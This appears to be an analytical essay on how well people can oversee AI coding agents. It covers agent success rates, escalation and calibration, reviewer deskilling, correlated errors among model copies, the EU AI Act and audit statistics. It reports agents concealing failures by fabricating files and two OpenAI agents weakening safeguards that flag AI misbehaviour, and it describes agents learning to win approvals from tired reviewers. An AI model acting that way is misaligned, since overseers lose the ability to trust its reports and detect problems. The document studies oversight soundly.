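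OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success ranged from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Handing over only the tasks that agents do well would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

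If rescuing a failed task takes a person a third as long as doing it from the start, Garicano's span formula implies that one person could support about 14 agents that watch training runs, but only four that write the code for running models. Doubling the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23 to 46 percent would raise the number of agents one person could support only from about four to between five and six. These figures hold only if the agents work at a person's pace. If they worked twice as fast, they would produce failures twice as fast, and one person could support half as many.

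For now, the laboratories mostly use the referral arrangement. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing and agents do bounded pieces of the work. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes a shift from writing code to specifying, verifying and designing systems. But these workplaces are unusual because the person who receives a failed task is often an expert who could have done it alone. An insurance office that gave the same agents to operators would need someone else to handle the tasks the agents failed.

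In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents. This shows how useful they find the agents, but not how well they could still work without them.

The completion rates also don't show what happened to the other 54% of tasks. The agent may have stopped and asked for help with most of them, or it may have handed in flawed work that a researcher had to catch.

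### Whether agents notice exceptions and report them

To escalate well, an agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly stated confidence of 80 to 100 percent whether or not they were right. They also cite researchers who blame training and testing methods for rewarding a confident guess over admitting ignorance.

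Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a small chance of being right does better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs k points and the chance of being right is p, guessing earns an average of

p − k(1 − p).

This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

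The penalty for a wrong guess can be far higher at work. If a mistake is fifty times as bad as having to ask a person, and the person would get it right, an agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2 percent. An agent that estimates this chance at 1 percent when it is actually 10 percent will go ahead when it should have asked.

An agent that guesses instead of asking will also seem to need less help than it does, like an operator who misses exceptions. Agents at work can look up facts or ask someone, but they have to notice when they need to. In the earlier tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents often failed to notice this need when a task lacked an essential detail.

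An agent may also fail to report a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. An operator who receives a finished document from such an agent has little reason to suspect that the agent never read one of the files it was supposed to summarise.

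It is a more serious failure when an agent does something that needs a person's permission without asking. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The agents should have asked first, because people relied on these safeguards to learn about other problems.

Two incidents can't show how often this happens, because nobody has published how many similar tasks agents completed properly. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a person's approval for any change to monitoring, whether or not the agent thinks it needs permission. But the company can write such rules only for exceptions it has foreseen, and each new rule gives people more requests to approve.

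### Whether people can still check the work

People who approve an agent's actions may gradually become worse at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "Oversight degrades the overseer."

Some argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than a person can read them. The person wants the job finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. Most requests for approval are harmless, so people get into the habit of approving them. They also lose skill because they do less of the underlying work, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

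Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make this worse through training. If a company treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains its agents to win more approvals, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would then approve these plans more readily, which would reinforce the behaviour. The paper presents this as a possible feedback loop and doesn't measure it.

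Research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversaw coding agents provides some direct evidence for the earlier steps. The developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Those shortcuts save time, but a test can't catch an error that its writer didn't think of.

The evidence for a general loss of thinking ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues point to an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues treat it as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved pupils' skills. AI may differ from calculators because it can do the reasoning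 as well as the arithmetic, but that is still a hypothesis.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also warns that relying on AI may weaken critical thinking. It cites the Polish colonoscopy study as one example, so on that point it adds expert opinion but no new measurements.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues followed students and staff at a German institute for six months. In the last of three surveys, participants got 95 percent of the simplest problems right but only 48 percent of the most complex. On the latter, where checking mattered most, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points. The survey had only 23 participants and no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

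*Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026) describes two incidents from March 2026 in which engineers acted on bad advice from AI. An engineer at Meta followed an AI's technical advice without adequately checking it, and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. An engineer working on Amazon's retail app caused an outage by following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated source.

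These incidents show a failure to check, but they don't show skill decay. The engineers may have been able to find the mistakes if they had looked. In that case, requiring a second person to review risky changes would help more than retraining. If the engineers couldn't have found the mistakes, the reviewer would need to know more than they did.

Weinschenk, who studies data-centre staffing at the Uptime Institute, also reports that some staff became so absorbed in scanning QR codes for an electronic checklist that they missed visible fuel and coolant leaks. The checklist was far simpler than an AI agent, but it drew people's attention away from problems it didn't cover.

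Some companies now use AI to train recruits from other industries quickly in specific data-centre tasks, and leave complex problems to a few experts. The recruits consult the AI and spend less time with senior staff, so they may never learn enough to replace the experts. Weinschenk draws on interviews and research from other industries, and acknowledges that there is little direct research on skill loss in data centres.

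A manager can't tell from approval records alone whether reviewers are still paying attention. If reviewers reject fewer of an agent's actions each month, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. The study of radiologists and blood clots had the same ambiguity. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors, which would help distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar test for the agent, in which someone deliberately deletes a file, asks the agent to summarise it, and checks whether the agent reports that it is missing.

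They also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This gives reviewers practice and makes them less likely to copy a wrong answer, but it takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Early research suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Monitoring reviewers also has a drawback, because employers could use the same data to judge their productivity.

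### Why copies of one model can fail together

A company might have several AI agents check each other's work instead of depending on human reviewers. This works well if the agents make different mistakes. If each agent missed 10 percent of errors and the misses were independent, three agents would all miss only 1 in 1,000 errors (0.1³).

Copies of one model are not independent in this way. They share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so a gap in the training data affects all of them. One copy may still catch what another missed, since models usually choose their words partly at random. But if the model has never learnt to recognise a certain kind of fault, running it again is unlikely to help.

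Let b be the share of errors that every copy misses, and r the chance that any one copy misses each of the others. Then n copies together miss

b + (1 − b)rⁿ.

If half of each agent's misses come from gaps that all copies share, b is 0.05 and r is about 0.053. Three copies together would miss 5.01 percent of errors, about fifty times as many as three independent checkers, and a hundred copies would still miss 5 percent.

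Using a model from another company helps if that model has different gaps. But agents from different companies can still share instructions, tools and documents. An outdated document like the one behind the Amazon outage could mislead any agent that relied on it.

Agents that exchange messages can also influence each other, so a company that relies on them to check each other has to confirm that they are working separately. But agents that share a task need to communicate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on failures in which one agent didn't pass on information another needed, or didn't ask for information it needed itself.

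Once somebody finds a fault in a model, the developer can correct it and update every copy, whereas a hospital that finds a common mistake among its nurses has to retrain each one. Testing one copy also reveals a good deal about the others. Both advantages depend on someone recognising the fault, and copies that share it are poorly placed to recognise it.

### What European law requires of overseers

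Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring and medical devices. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this includes being able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

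Under the original act, these duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Many office and coding agents are not classed as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the incidents at Meta and Amazon even if it had been in force.

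Gan and Gan point out that the act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they have. A hospital could appoint an experienced radiologist to oversee an AI system, who might then read hardly any scans alone over the next five years. A regulator could argue that "necessary competence" is a continuing requirement, but would need a way to measure that competence.

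Aviation rules are more specific. To fly a type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. That rule alone doesn't preserve every skill a pilot may need in an emergency. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand, because continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce that skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand, which it would need to know to tell whether its advice was working.

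A similar rule for AI overseers could require them to handle some cases without the system and take regular tests on others. The tests should include cases where the system is running but gives a wrong answer, because an overseer who works well alone may still accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently. The amount of practice could then depend on the test results, as Gan and Gan propose.

### Whether better AI makes human expertise unnecessary

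Some people expect deskilling to stop being a problem as AI improves. If an agent makes almost no mistakes, it may not matter that the person approving its work has forgotten how to do it.

Better automation can outweigh a loss of skill if the remaining mistakes are not much more harmful than the old ones. It did so in the simulation by Gan and Gan, and probably in aviation.

Machines can also do some kinds of checking. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a fairly simple program can verify every step, even if the AI system is untrustworthy. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, but that usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

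Much other work has no such test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. A program can confirm that an experiment's code ran without errors, but someone has to judge whether the experiment answered the question.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a stronger form of the objection, that AI systems will become aligned (reliably doing what people intend) and no longer need vigilant oversight. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and warn that training on people's approval could make matters worse if those people have become poor judges. These points don't prove that oversight will always be necessary, but a company that wants to stop overseeing its AI needs good evidence that this is safe, and gathering that evidence takes expertise.

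Suppose experts audit 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no serious error. If they would have recognised every serious error, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they would have recognised only half, the same clean audit supports a limit of only 1 in 500. In general, the limit is about

3 / (nd),

where n is the number of cases audited and d is the share of serious errors the experts would recognise. As d falls, a clean audit means less, and the audit itself gives no sign of this. The company would have to measure d separately, for instance by planting errors.

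Judging AI may also become harder as AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where experts discussed whether AI would come to do all AI research. Some observers think this could leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see using AI for research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

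Even if the second group is right, companies may still need experts. Auditing a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work, so most employees could safely lose some skills if the audits were good enough. The auditors would have to keep those skills, so a company would need to give them enough unassisted work to keep d high. It would also need to train their replacements, who will have started their careers after the agents took over the routine cases.
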